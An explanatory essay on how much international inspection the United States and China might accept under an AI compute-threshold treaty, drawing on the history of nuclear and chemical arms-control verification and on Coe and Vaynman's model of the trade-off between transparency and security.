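# How Much International Inspection Would the Major AI Powers Accept?

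## What an inspection asks of a sovereign state

In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a place on a state's territory to check compliance with an agreement. Arms control has relied on such visits for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to civil nuclear plants to confirm that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also inspects chemical plants, and American and Russian officers counted each other's missiles for years.

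An international agreement to limit AI would also need a way to check compliance. One common proposal is a compute threshold, a number of computing operations above which states would have to declare an AI training run, open it to monitoring or forbid it. Checking such a limit closely means getting inspectors or their instruments into data centres, the large buildings where thousands of specialised chips train AI models. The consent of the United States and China matters most, since they lead the field, and both treat these sites as matters of national security. How much inspection they would accept depends first on what it requires the host state to give up.

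### Consent at signature, at ratification and at the door

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. Foreign officials have no general right to enter and inspect it, however serious their suspicions. The International Court of Justice ruled on a related question in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, which had cited Nicaragua's military build-up to justify its actions against that country. The Court held that international law limits a sovereign state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise, and that this applies to every state. The ruling concerned limits on weapons rather than inspections, but it is a short step to conclude that states also have no general duty to let others count their weapons.

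An inspection right is therefore a concession that other states have to bargain for. It binds only the states that make it, because under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. A Chinese-American treaty on AI would not by itself open data centres in the Persian Gulf to inspection, regardless of who owned the chips inside.

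Governments consent to a treaty in stages. They first sign the text, which sets out what inspectors may do. Signature can bind a state at once if the parties agree, but major treaties usually also require ratification, the domestic approval that binds a state to a treaty it has signed. Until it ratifies, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, unless it makes clear that it will not join. Inspectors have no right of entry during this period unless the parties have agreed to apply the treaty provisionally.

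In the United States, the president's representatives negotiate and sign a treaty, and the president then submits it to the Senate. Ratification needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block a treaty when all 100 attend. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent.

In China, the State Council, which is the central government, negotiates and signs treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify important ones, and the president then ratifies in line with that decision. The Communist Party leads both bodies, so the Standing Committee is unlikely to openly reject a signed treaty, but the leadership can leave one unratified indefinitely.

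Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and may not use domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. The host is therefore legally bound to admit the later inspections it agreed to, but in practice inspectors still depend on it for visas, escorts, transport and access to the site. In August 2022, Russia stopped American inspections under New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) recounts that Moscow suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and that Washington later revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would keep observing the limits on warheads, but neither could any longer check the other's compliance through on-site inspections.

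Iran is the harsher case. As a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, it must accept IAEA inspection. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants in June 2025, the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation (IAEA, 2025). That September Iran and the agency agreed on "practical modalities" for the inspectors' return (UN News, *Nuclear watchdog chief announces breakthrough on Iran monitoring*, 2025). But by the following February Iran was calling normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (PBS News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*), although inspectors had by then visited nearly all of the undamaged sites.

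In September 2026, France, Germany, Britain and the United States insisted that Iran's obligations were not negotiable and that nothing could suspend them (published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Iran said in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also reaffirmed its commitment to resume inspections when conditions allowed. Inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter.

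Because Iran was under bombardment, its case is a poor guide to what a great power would accept in peacetime, but it is more useful for showing what happens after a refusal. The IAEA cannot force its way in, so it referred the matter to the Security Council, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China are permanent members with a veto, so this last resort would fail against either of them. Their consent to each visit would therefore have to depend on their continuing interest in the agreement.

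### What makes an inspection intrusive

Intrusiveness is how much an inspection lets outsiders see, touch, copy or interrupt, including things the agreement does not cover. It is a standard subject of negotiation. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a workshop run by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where 25 participants from nuclear and non-nuclear states practised negotiating the verification of warheads. The workshop's topics included the balance between confidence and intrusiveness.

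Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party may demand a short-notice inspection of any site it suspects in another party's territory, whether or not the host has declared the site. This is called a challenge inspection. The host gets as little as 12 hours' warning before the team reaches the border, and it must let the inspection go ahead. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarter majority. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

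The host has given up a great deal on notice, undeclared sites and the right to refuse. In return, it gets some protections in the convention's annex, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts under the title *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. No citizen of the accusing state may join the team. The accuser may send an observer, whom the host can turn away, but the refusal goes on record. The inspection may last no longer than 84 hours unless the host agrees to more, and the host can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before letting it inside the perimeter. During that wait, the inspectors watch the exits and log the vehicles that leave.

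Once inside, inspectors have managed access, which means the host may cover, remove or restrict sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question. Its staff may clear papers from offices, shroud equipment and log off computers. They may limit sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals, so that the results reveal nothing else about what the plant makes. They may also have inspectors pick a share of the buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden has an innocent purpose.

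The least intrusive kind of monitoring is by national technical means, in which a state uses satellites, seismic stations and signals intelligence to monitor another from outside its territory, without needing its permission. American and Soviet rights to inspect under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles expired on 31 May 2001, but satellite surveillance continued (*Verification, Compliance and Enforcement*, 2015). For AI, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for the heat that data centres give off and for unusual patterns in electricity use and chip imports. These methods can find a large data centre but are poor at revealing what its chips are computing, and a determined state could put the building underground or disguise it as another kind of heavy power user.

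A state may also have to accept instruments left on site. Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires both inspection and monitoring with such instruments wherever a state stores or destroys chemical weapons. The IAEA fits nuclear material with numbered seals that show if anyone has opened them. A seal or camera stays in place for years, but unlike an inspector, it can't check the next room or question an engineer.

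Inspectors make routine visits to sites that the host has declared, to check its declarations. New START allowed each side 18 a year. This agreed annual maximum that a state must accept is called an inspection quota. Routine visits are fairly comfortable for the host, which knows where the inspectors will go and can prepare. However, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA's older system, which focused on declared nuclear facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although in each case the weapons programme came to light or ended before it had produced a bomb. Challenge inspections close that gap by exposing every other building in the country to a possible visit.

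The scale is only a rough one. Resident inspectors, who live near a site and watch it continuously, seem to belong at the top, yet they may learn far less than a visitor who spends one afternoon reading a design file. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, each side kept inspectors at certain of the other's facilities around the clock for years. According to case studies by Wasil and colleagues, their job was to check vehicles and containers large enough to hold a treaty-limited item, so they saw mostly what went in and out. A government may well prefer permanent inspectors at the gate to a short visit inside its laboratory.

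### One imagined data centre

Suppose that the United States and China agree to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors arrive at a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. (The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) The host has already revealed the building's location, which an enemy could use for targeting. Baker considers this tolerable because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

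The inspectors begin by counting chips and matching serial numbers against the declared inventory. This gives them the site's capacity. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds.

If the chips run at 40 per cent of their capacity, the site performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches the threshold in about 29 days. An inspector who has counted the chips therefore knows that the operator could break the rule within a month, but not whether it did. With 1,000 chips the same run would take about eight years, so the count alone would nearly rule out a violation. The count exposes a secret, the size and quality of the host's computing power. It could also embarrass China by revealing chips acquired despite American export controls.

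Inspectors could next ask for power and network logs, which give evidence of how a site is used as well as its capacity. They can estimate the number of operations performed from electricity consumption, though Wasil and colleagues, in their survey of verification methods, caution that coarse readings may catch only large violations. Network traffic helps distinguish one kind of work from another. Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips exchanging data in step, while answering users' questions is split into many smaller jobs. By sharing these logs, the host reveals when a big project began, how long it ran and how efficiently its engineers use their machines. If an intelligence agency rents part of the building, the logs may also reveal which weeks it was busy.

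An operator can doctor logs or hide some of the hardware, so a suspicious inspector will next ask to examine the training workload itself, meaning the code, the records of the run and perhaps samples of the data. Wasil and colleagues think that detecting a forbidden run in this way would probably also require chips that keep their own activity logs, so that inspectors can check that only licensed code has run. Examining the workload could properly establish whether the state is complying with the treaty, but it would also expose the developer's methods, which rivals would value highly, and the model's purpose, which may be military. Much of this is collateral information, which is anything an inspector learns beyond whether the state is complying, and the state cannot take it back once the inspector has seen it.

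The chemical weapons rules would fit data centres badly. They let the host log off its computers, which leaves inspectors plenty to examine in a chemical plant, but in a data centre inspectors need to examine the computers themselves. Watching the exits for 108 hours makes sense when evidence would have to leave by lorry, but a data centre operator can erase a training record in minutes without moving anything off site. Narrower forms of access could rule out a forbidden training run without showing what the chips were doing, though these depend on techniques still in development.

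Finally, an inspector might ask to see the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Inspectors would have little reason to ask when checking a rule about operations, but they might when checking a rule about abilities. Baker gives the example of an agreement to halt training once a model's skill at cyberattack reaches a certain level. Even then, inspectors could put test questions to the model while the host kept the weights, and the host would have good reason to insist on this. Unlike someone who photographs a missile and still has to build one, someone who copies the weights has the model and needs only enough chips to run it. They can also search it for weaknesses to use against its owner.

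## Why proving compliance can endanger security

Stealing a model's weights would be an extreme case of a wider problem, which is that almost anything an inspector sees could help the inspector's government in a later war or arms race. The layout of a missile plant helps a bomber crew hit it, and a half-empty ammunition depot shows how long an army could fight. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this risk is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

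The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, although rivals could in principle negotiate the same outcome without the expense. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why they fail to do so, because a state that wants to prove it isn't cheating can let the other side in to look. Their model tries to explain why states often won't allow this.

### The model

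In the game, two states bargain over a dispute in rounds. One, the host, could build up its arms, and the other, the watcher, does not want it to. In each round, the watcher either offers a settlement or takes some costly action against the host, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The host decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then chooses in secret whether to try to arm. The attempt costs something and may fail.

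If the host cheats successfully, both sides learn of it immediately. If it tries and fails, the watcher may find out, and is more likely to if the host is open. The watcher may miss cheating, but it never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman think a few false alarms would change little, though a deal gets harder to sustain as they multiply. In any later conflict, the watcher does at least as well, and the host at least as badly, as if the host had stayed closed.

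Without a deal, the host arms and stays closed, and the watcher tolerates this, builds weapons of its own, or goes to war. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that the host stays closed to keep the watcher from exploiting what it would see, not to hide its arming, which the watcher already assumes.

A deal rewards the host for not arming by giving it better settlements. Sometimes the watcher can police the deal with national technical means alone. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, and it can exist when

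δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right-hand side is the host's temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and works with probability λ, and G is what the host gains from new arms compared with what it gets once the deal has collapsed. The left-hand side is what cheating puts at risk. S is the total saving from the deal, and so the most that the watcher can offer as a reward. The host loses that reward if its attempt works, or if the attempt fails and the watcher detects it, which happens with probability τ. (δ, slightly less than one, discounts the future.)

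The host would therefore cheat if τ fell below some minimum. This minimum rises when cheating is quicker or more rewarding. For example, limiting a country to 100 nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, since a few hidden bombs matter less to a country that already has 100.

If satellites and spies can't reach the floor, the host has to let inspectors in. But the watcher must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or out-arm the host than to keep the deal. No settlement can satisfy both sides if what the watcher could get by fighting a host it has inspected, plus what the host could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, is more than the total value in dispute. One of them will then break the deal. This sets a ceiling on openness. An open deal, meaning one with inspections or other cooperation from the host, can exist only if the floor is no higher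 than the ceiling.

Oddly, this theory implies that some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspections leaked nothing of military use. Under perfect monitoring, a host that cheats gains only what it would have gained by arming without a deal, and the watcher responds just as quickly as it would have without one. The watcher therefore risks nothing by agreeing, and both sides save money while the deal holds. The obstacle to a deal is what else the inspectors would see, rather than the power of the weapon itself.

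The appendix also covers the case in which both states can arm and inspect each other. The savings from a deal must then outweigh both temptations, and a severe trade-off on either side rules out an open deal. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for a state that controls its press and whose military runs the relevant sites. This suggests China would usually set the limit on inspection, although an American data centre that also handles intelligence work poses the same problem.

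### An invented example

Suppose that everything in dispute is worth 100 units. Without a deal there is an arms race that wastes 10 of them, leaving 55 for the watcher and 35 for the host. If the host gets new weapons first, it ends up with 70. Each attempt costs 1 unit and succeeds one time in five. (All the figures are invented, and the sums ignore the discount on the future.)

An attempt to arm uses up 1 unit and has a 0.2 probability of gaining the host 35, so it gains 6 units on average. If the attempt works, or if it fails and the watcher notices, the host loses the 10 units that the deal saves. Its expected loss is therefore 10 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), where τ is the watcher's chance of noticing a failed attempt. To deter the host, this loss must be at least 6 units, so τ must be at least 0.5. That chance applies in every round, so a host whose attempts failed three times running would have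 only one chance in eight of escaping notice.

The ceiling on transparency depends on what the host could expect if it expelled the inspectors and started to arm, which is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 35, or 42 units. (The cost of the attempt cancels against the value of the current round.) The deal must give the host at least that much, which leaves at most 58 for the watcher. Suppose the watcher's satellites give it a τ of 0.1, and each further 0.1 from inspections adds 1.5 units to what it can expect from a conflict. Its 55 units then rise to 58 when τ reaches 0.3. Past that point, it would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. Transparency must be at least 0.5 to provide assurance but at most 0.3 to keep the host secure, so no deal exists, although one would save 10 units.

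Better satellites could change this. If they provide 0.5 openness on their own, the watcher needs no inspectors. If they provide only 0.3, inspections can safely add the remaining 0.2. Narrower access would also help. If inspectors could get the answer they need from an instrument that leaks a third as much, the ceiling would rise to 0.7, and any openness between 0.5 and 0.7 would do. The parties could also choose a looser limit. If that cut the host's gain from cheating from 35 units to 25, and the deal still saved 10, the floor would fall to 0.25.

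### How well the history fits

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Their evidence is mostly what officials wrote and said at the time about whether their own country's intelligence was good enough and what inspectors might expose. The arms races of these periods account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

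Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships by treaty, at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. They did so without inspections because a battleship took years to build and spies could hardly miss it. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civil to military work, and conscription let armies expand fast, so France insisted on inspections for air and land forces. Britain refused. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. The governments failed to agree on limits for these forces, which they couldn't monitor without inspections.

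Much of the British worry, however, was about France, which Britain had promised to defend against Germany. Ministers feared that French inspectors would see that the promise was hollow. This is certainly a drawback of openness, but not quite the one in the model.

Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. In captured recordings, Saddam Hussein and his officials discuss the danger that inspections would pose to the regime's security. The recordings are unusually direct evidence of motive. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam's life, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq's experience also shows why a neutral monitor, one of the remedies Coe and Vaynman suggest, may not reassure a host.

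They go further and argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. The evidence for this is weaker, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and Washington was already supporting efforts to overthrow Saddam.

For the Cold War, Coe and Vaynman compare failed negotiations with later successes. A missile freeze proposed in 1964 would have required inspections and failed, while the SALT I agreement of 1972 relied on satellites. Talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled while the United States was asking for access almost anywhere, and succeeded in 1987 with narrower inspections. The two rivals were the same in each comparison, but much else differed. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in the appendix that a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States, and that internal Soviet records are scarce.

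The appendix also reports that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, because they were confident Moscow would refuse. Complaints about espionage can be just as insincere, since a government that doesn't want a treaty can always say that inspectors are spies. Public statements are therefore poor evidence of how severe the trade-off was, and the British cabinet papers and the Iraqi recordings are much better evidence.

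### Why AI may be a hard case

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the wider economy. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely embedded.

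Vaynman and Volpe apply this to 24 military technologies, some of which changed character over time. A civil uranium plant can look just like a military one, but nuclear sites are separate from most other activity, so states have tolerated inspectors there. Warships belong to a much larger maritime industry but are easy to recognise. The problem is technologies that are both hard to distinguish and deeply embedded, a group they call the "dead zone". They place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 in this group. The only arms control treaty they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing system of verification.

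Both difficulties arose in efforts to ban anti-satellite weapons. In talks in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was not a weapon. Inspections might have helped, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that they could expose sensitive military and civilian information.

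Vaynman and Volpe also have a different explanation for SALT I, which is that the rockets themselves had changed by the early 1970s. The Soviet Union was putting its missiles in silos, while its space rockets still stood on large launch pads, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. If they are right, better satellites mattered less, and better sensors may do less for verifying AI agreements than the history suggests.

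Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI systems to face insurmountable problems, because any sign of a system's purpose would lie deep in its code. They suggest that states limit how they use AI instead. A compute threshold is somewhat different because it applies to chips and buildings. Vaynman and Volpe have no close precedent for it, since they leave components such as microprocessors out of their data. A training cluster is large and conspicuous, like a uranium plant, but its users may be as varied as those of biotechnology. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), who apply Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to AI, note that states have sometimes limited weapons despite it.

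New monitoring tools may not help. Vaynman (2021) warns in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that information collected to check an agreement can also give a military advantage. Vaynman would judge a new tool by what it lets a state see without the other's help, whether the parties can show that they control the information it collects, and how it affects concealment. In the invented example, a better satellite might increase both the watcher's 55 units and its chance of catching the host.

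Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring of AI can make agreement harder, because demands for proof and fear of espionage make each other worse. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. Monitors would collect chip inventories and usage records, and AI tools could search these for an undeclared run. The same tools could work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing is. The host must also worry about what future tools will find in the stored records, so it hands over less. Opponents of the agreement at home can use the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and makes the host even more afraid of espionage.

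This mechanism is plausible, but Daley doesn't estimate the strength of any link, and such a loop could stabilise rather than escalate. Satellites helped avoid the problem in the Cold War because nobody had to consent to them, but they are less useful for checking what happens inside a data centre. Daley's main remedy is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host check what leaves the building. This is meant only to slow the loop, and Daley says it is conjecture whether such filtering can withstand a hostile state.

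Daley also stresses speed, because discovering a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the AI model is too late to serve as a warning. This challenges Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a host can't get far in one round before the watcher responds. Coe and Vaynman also assume that successful arming becomes public at once, because a state will want to show off its new power when it bargains. A government with a much more capable AI model might well prefer to keep it secret for a while. If so, an AI agreement would need closer monitoring than their analysis implies.

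### Other reasons for having no deal

Perhaps the great powers don't want an agreement enough. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that they must be open to a deal before the design of inspections matters. The danger of nuclear war became clear only with the Cuban missile crisis, and Weisiger sees nothing comparable since. Governments also fear that if they look eager, their rivals will demand concessions on other issues.

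Coe and Vaynman's theory can explain some of this. In the invented example, if the arms race wasted 8 units instead of 10, the floor would rise from 0.5 to about 0.69. But the theory assumes that leaders see the savings, and less intrusive inspections won't persuade a government that sees none.

A state that expects its lead to last is even harder to persuade. Daley accepts that such a state would have no reason to join, since even giving its rival advance warning would weaken its advantage. Writing about nuclear weapons, Coe and Vaynman argue that a state that believes in superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible, so the belief alone cannot prevent a deal. But this holds only if the rival has enough to offer, and a country that thought AI would bring it permanent dominance might want more than any rival would concede.

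Expecting the other side to cheat seems to be less of an obstacle to an agreement than people often suppose. Egel and Vaynman (2021) note in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of its 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States still concluded the 1987 missile treaty and began negotiating START I before the two governments settled the dispute in 1989. Each side needed to think the other would benefit from an agreement, but it didn't need to trust the other to comply.

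Coe and Vaynman treat domestic opposition largely as a consequence of the trade-off. They argue that if openness did no harm, each government could accept whatever inspections the other's hawks demanded. But they assume that those inspections would satisfy the hawks. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, points out that opponents can present every imaginable evasion as proof that a treaty is unverifiable. Allan Krass, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 1985, thought that attitudes to verification mostly followed political changes elsewhere.

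In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) gives domestic politics a much larger role in explaining when rivals reach agreements and why some of these include intensive verification. Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader or public unrest, can help bring about agreements by making a rival's future conduct less certain. States that had relied on informal understandings may then hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, while those that had expected deception may take a calculated risk on one with intensive verification.

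The book returns to the 1987 missile treaty, which Coe and Vaynman had attributed to a milder trade-off. Both explanations could be right, because Soviet political leaders decided the generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. If the trade-off depends partly on who is judging it, it can ease or worsen without any change in technology. If Washington and Beijing expect deception from each other, a closely inspected AI agreement may have to wait for a change of leadership or an upheaval that makes one of them willing to take the risk.

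## Soviet refusal of inspectors, 1946 to the early 1980s

For about forty years, until it changed course after 1985, the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors check its weapons. Its diplomats usually said that inspectors would be spies, which is the danger at the centre of Coe and Vaynman's theory. But the government also made offers of its own, and these give a fair idea of which kinds of access it could tolerate. (The talks on a nuclear test ban that stalled in 1963 over the yearly number of inspections are a case of their own.)

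### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission was the financier Bernard Baruch. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch expected ownership to make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any such plant run by someone else would be illegal, and inspectors would not need to determine its purpose. But the authority would also continuously survey the world's uranium and thorium, which meant sending foreign geologists around the Soviet interior.

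Baruch also wanted to punish violators without letting any great power veto the decision in the Security Council. He argued there would be no time for debate. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a plant from the authority might need only 12 months. The United States would wait until the control system was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its knowledge.

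Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. His draft convention banned the use, production and storage of atomic weapons, and gave states three months from its entry into force to destroy their stocks. They would then have three more months to pass laws punishing violators. It did not provide for inspectors, and a secret cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) records that Gromyko left policing and sanctions for a committee to study. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace.

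Whether disarmament or inspection came first, one side would have been exposed if the agreement had collapsed halfway. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without being able to check whether Moscow was building its own. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, explains that Washington was demobilising quickly, saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe and would not give up the bomb without adequate controls.

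Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko complained that the United States was using continued production as a lever for political pressure. At the Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he said, "Before you control anything you must decide for what purpose." His more practical objection was that Baruch had set out a detailed programme for inspecting raw materials but no date for inspecting the plants that made nuclear fuel. The leading plants were American, so if the plan had failed after the raw materials were inspected, the United States would have learned where the Soviet Union's uranium was without opening its own plants to inspection.

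Perhaps neither government wanted the deal much. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, which any competent inspectorate would have looked for. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables that Stalin exchanged with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the autumn of 1946. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. When Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking it for this, Stalin took two days to approve a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Holloway cautions that this care over wording does not show that either man wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

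According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman refused to eliminate American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build any. Baruch had added mandatory inspections and the threat of sanctions to an earlier American plan. The commission endorsed his proposals by ten votes to none at the end of December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them.

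The Soviet position on inspection shifted afterwards. In 1947 Gromyko told the Council that the control body could make decisions by majority vote, including on inspections, provided that the great powers kept their veto over sanctions. That June he proposed periodic inspections of atomic plants and special investigations of suspected violations. By January 1952, Moscow was proposing that the ban and the controls take effect together, though the controllers were not to interfere in a country's internal affairs. Western governments thought this made it too easy to hide plants. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb and had less reason to insist that the Americans disarm first.

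### Control posts and Open Skies

Moscow made an early offer on 10 May 1955, published in English as *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), which accepted ceilings on troop numbers that Britain and France had suggested. The Soviets also admitted that a government could make nuclear weapons without inspectors finding out, and that countries so suspicious of each other would not open their industries to inspection. They proposed that inspectors watch for an attack instead, from fixed control posts at large ports, railway junctions, airfields and main roads, and raise the alarm if forces began to gather.

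A host country revealed little by allowing inspectors at railway junctions, because they could see trains go by but learn little about what the factories made. The inspections were of some use to the other side while armies moved by rail, but much less once a war could start with missiles launched from silos.

President Eisenhower responded at the Geneva summit in July with a proposal later known as Open Skies. The two countries would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet leaders refused, saying that the flights would be used for spying. Premier Nikolai Bulganin added in a letter that September that the plan left out forces stationed in allied countries and would not remove any weapons. The following March, the Soviet leaders also rejected a trial over a strip of each country 300 miles long and 100 miles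 wide.

In 1957, however, the Soviets offered to open about 2.78 million square miles of their territory to aerial photography in return for about 2.73 million square miles of the United States. The Soviet share lay mostly in eastern Siberia and the Far East, a long way from Moscow and the main industrial regions, while the American share covered the western part of the country. Photographs of the Soviet area would have revealed less, and the Americans declined.

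### The arms that remained

In September 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed at the United Nations that all states disarm completely. In the proposal, which Coe and Vaynman quote, the Soviet Union acknowledged a "contradiction" between the need to give inspectors access to military sites and the fear that, until disarmament was complete, inspectors would use what they saw against the host. It also warned that inspection might become "a kind of foreign patronage". It therefore proposed increasing inspection in step with disarmament, so that inspectors would have full access only once disarmament was complete.

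Two years later, the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, agreed on principles for complete disarmament. These promised inspectors unrestricted access, without veto, to all places necessary for effective verification. The significance of this apparent Soviet concession depended on what inspectors needed to verify. McCloy wanted a clause allowing them to confirm that the forces each side retained did not exceed the agreed levels. Zorin refused, and McCloy left it out to save the joint statement. In an exchange of letters on 20 September 1961, McCloy said that the United States still held to the clause, and Zorin replied that it would create a system of "legalized espionage".

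Suppose a country declares 1,000 missiles and agrees to destroy 300. Under the Soviet approach, inspectors would watch the 300 being destroyed but would not know whether the country had 700 left or 1,200, so they could not verify that it was keeping to the limit. Under the American approach, they would also have to count the remaining 700 and search for undeclared missiles, which would show the country's enemy where to find every missile it still relied on.

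The following year, the United States proposed a compromise. Each country would divide itself into zones, and inspectors would choose a few to search, adding more as disarmament advanced. Most of the country would stay closed at first, but no government could know which zone would be inspected next. The Soviet Union rejected this too.

A compute threshold for AI has a worse version of the same problem, because it would leave almost all computing legal. Watching an operator dismantle a few chips would prove very little, so inspectors would have to check the remaining machines, the ones the host most wants to protect.

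### What SALT could count from space

By the late 1960s, the United States could use satellites to answer part of McCloy's question without Soviet consent. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972, one on missile defences and an interim one on long-range missiles. Each side would check the other by national technical means, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or hide things to impede verification. With these promises, both governments agreed to tolerate spying from space.

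Without inspectors, negotiators could limit only what satellites could see. Coe and Vaynman point out that American satellites could reliably find launchers but not missiles, so negotiators moved from limiting missiles to limiting silos and submarines. The interim agreement froze land-based launchers at roughly 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. It did not limit spare missiles in storage or long-range bombers.

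The freeze also did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which turned out to be its most serious omission. The United States had begun fitting several independently aimed warheads to a single missile in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. Satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. The Soviet force of 308 heavy missiles, each able to carry ten warheads, could threaten about 3,000 targets without breaking the freeze. Both sides added thousands of warheads during the decade.

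SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, avoided some of the need for inspectors through a counting rule. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Since the tests were visible from outside the country, nobody had to open a missile. The two governments also agreed to exchange figures for their own forces, a considerable step for a Soviet military that had left American negotiators to supply the numbers for both sides. The treaty never entered into force, and it gave inspectors no right to visit bases.

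SALT suggests that rivals can agree on substantial arms limits without inspectors if they choose the right thing to count. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on large data centres. Just as SALT left warheads uncounted, that limit would not cover better algorithms, which let a developer train a stronger model on the same chips.

### Partial concessions, 1976 to 1982

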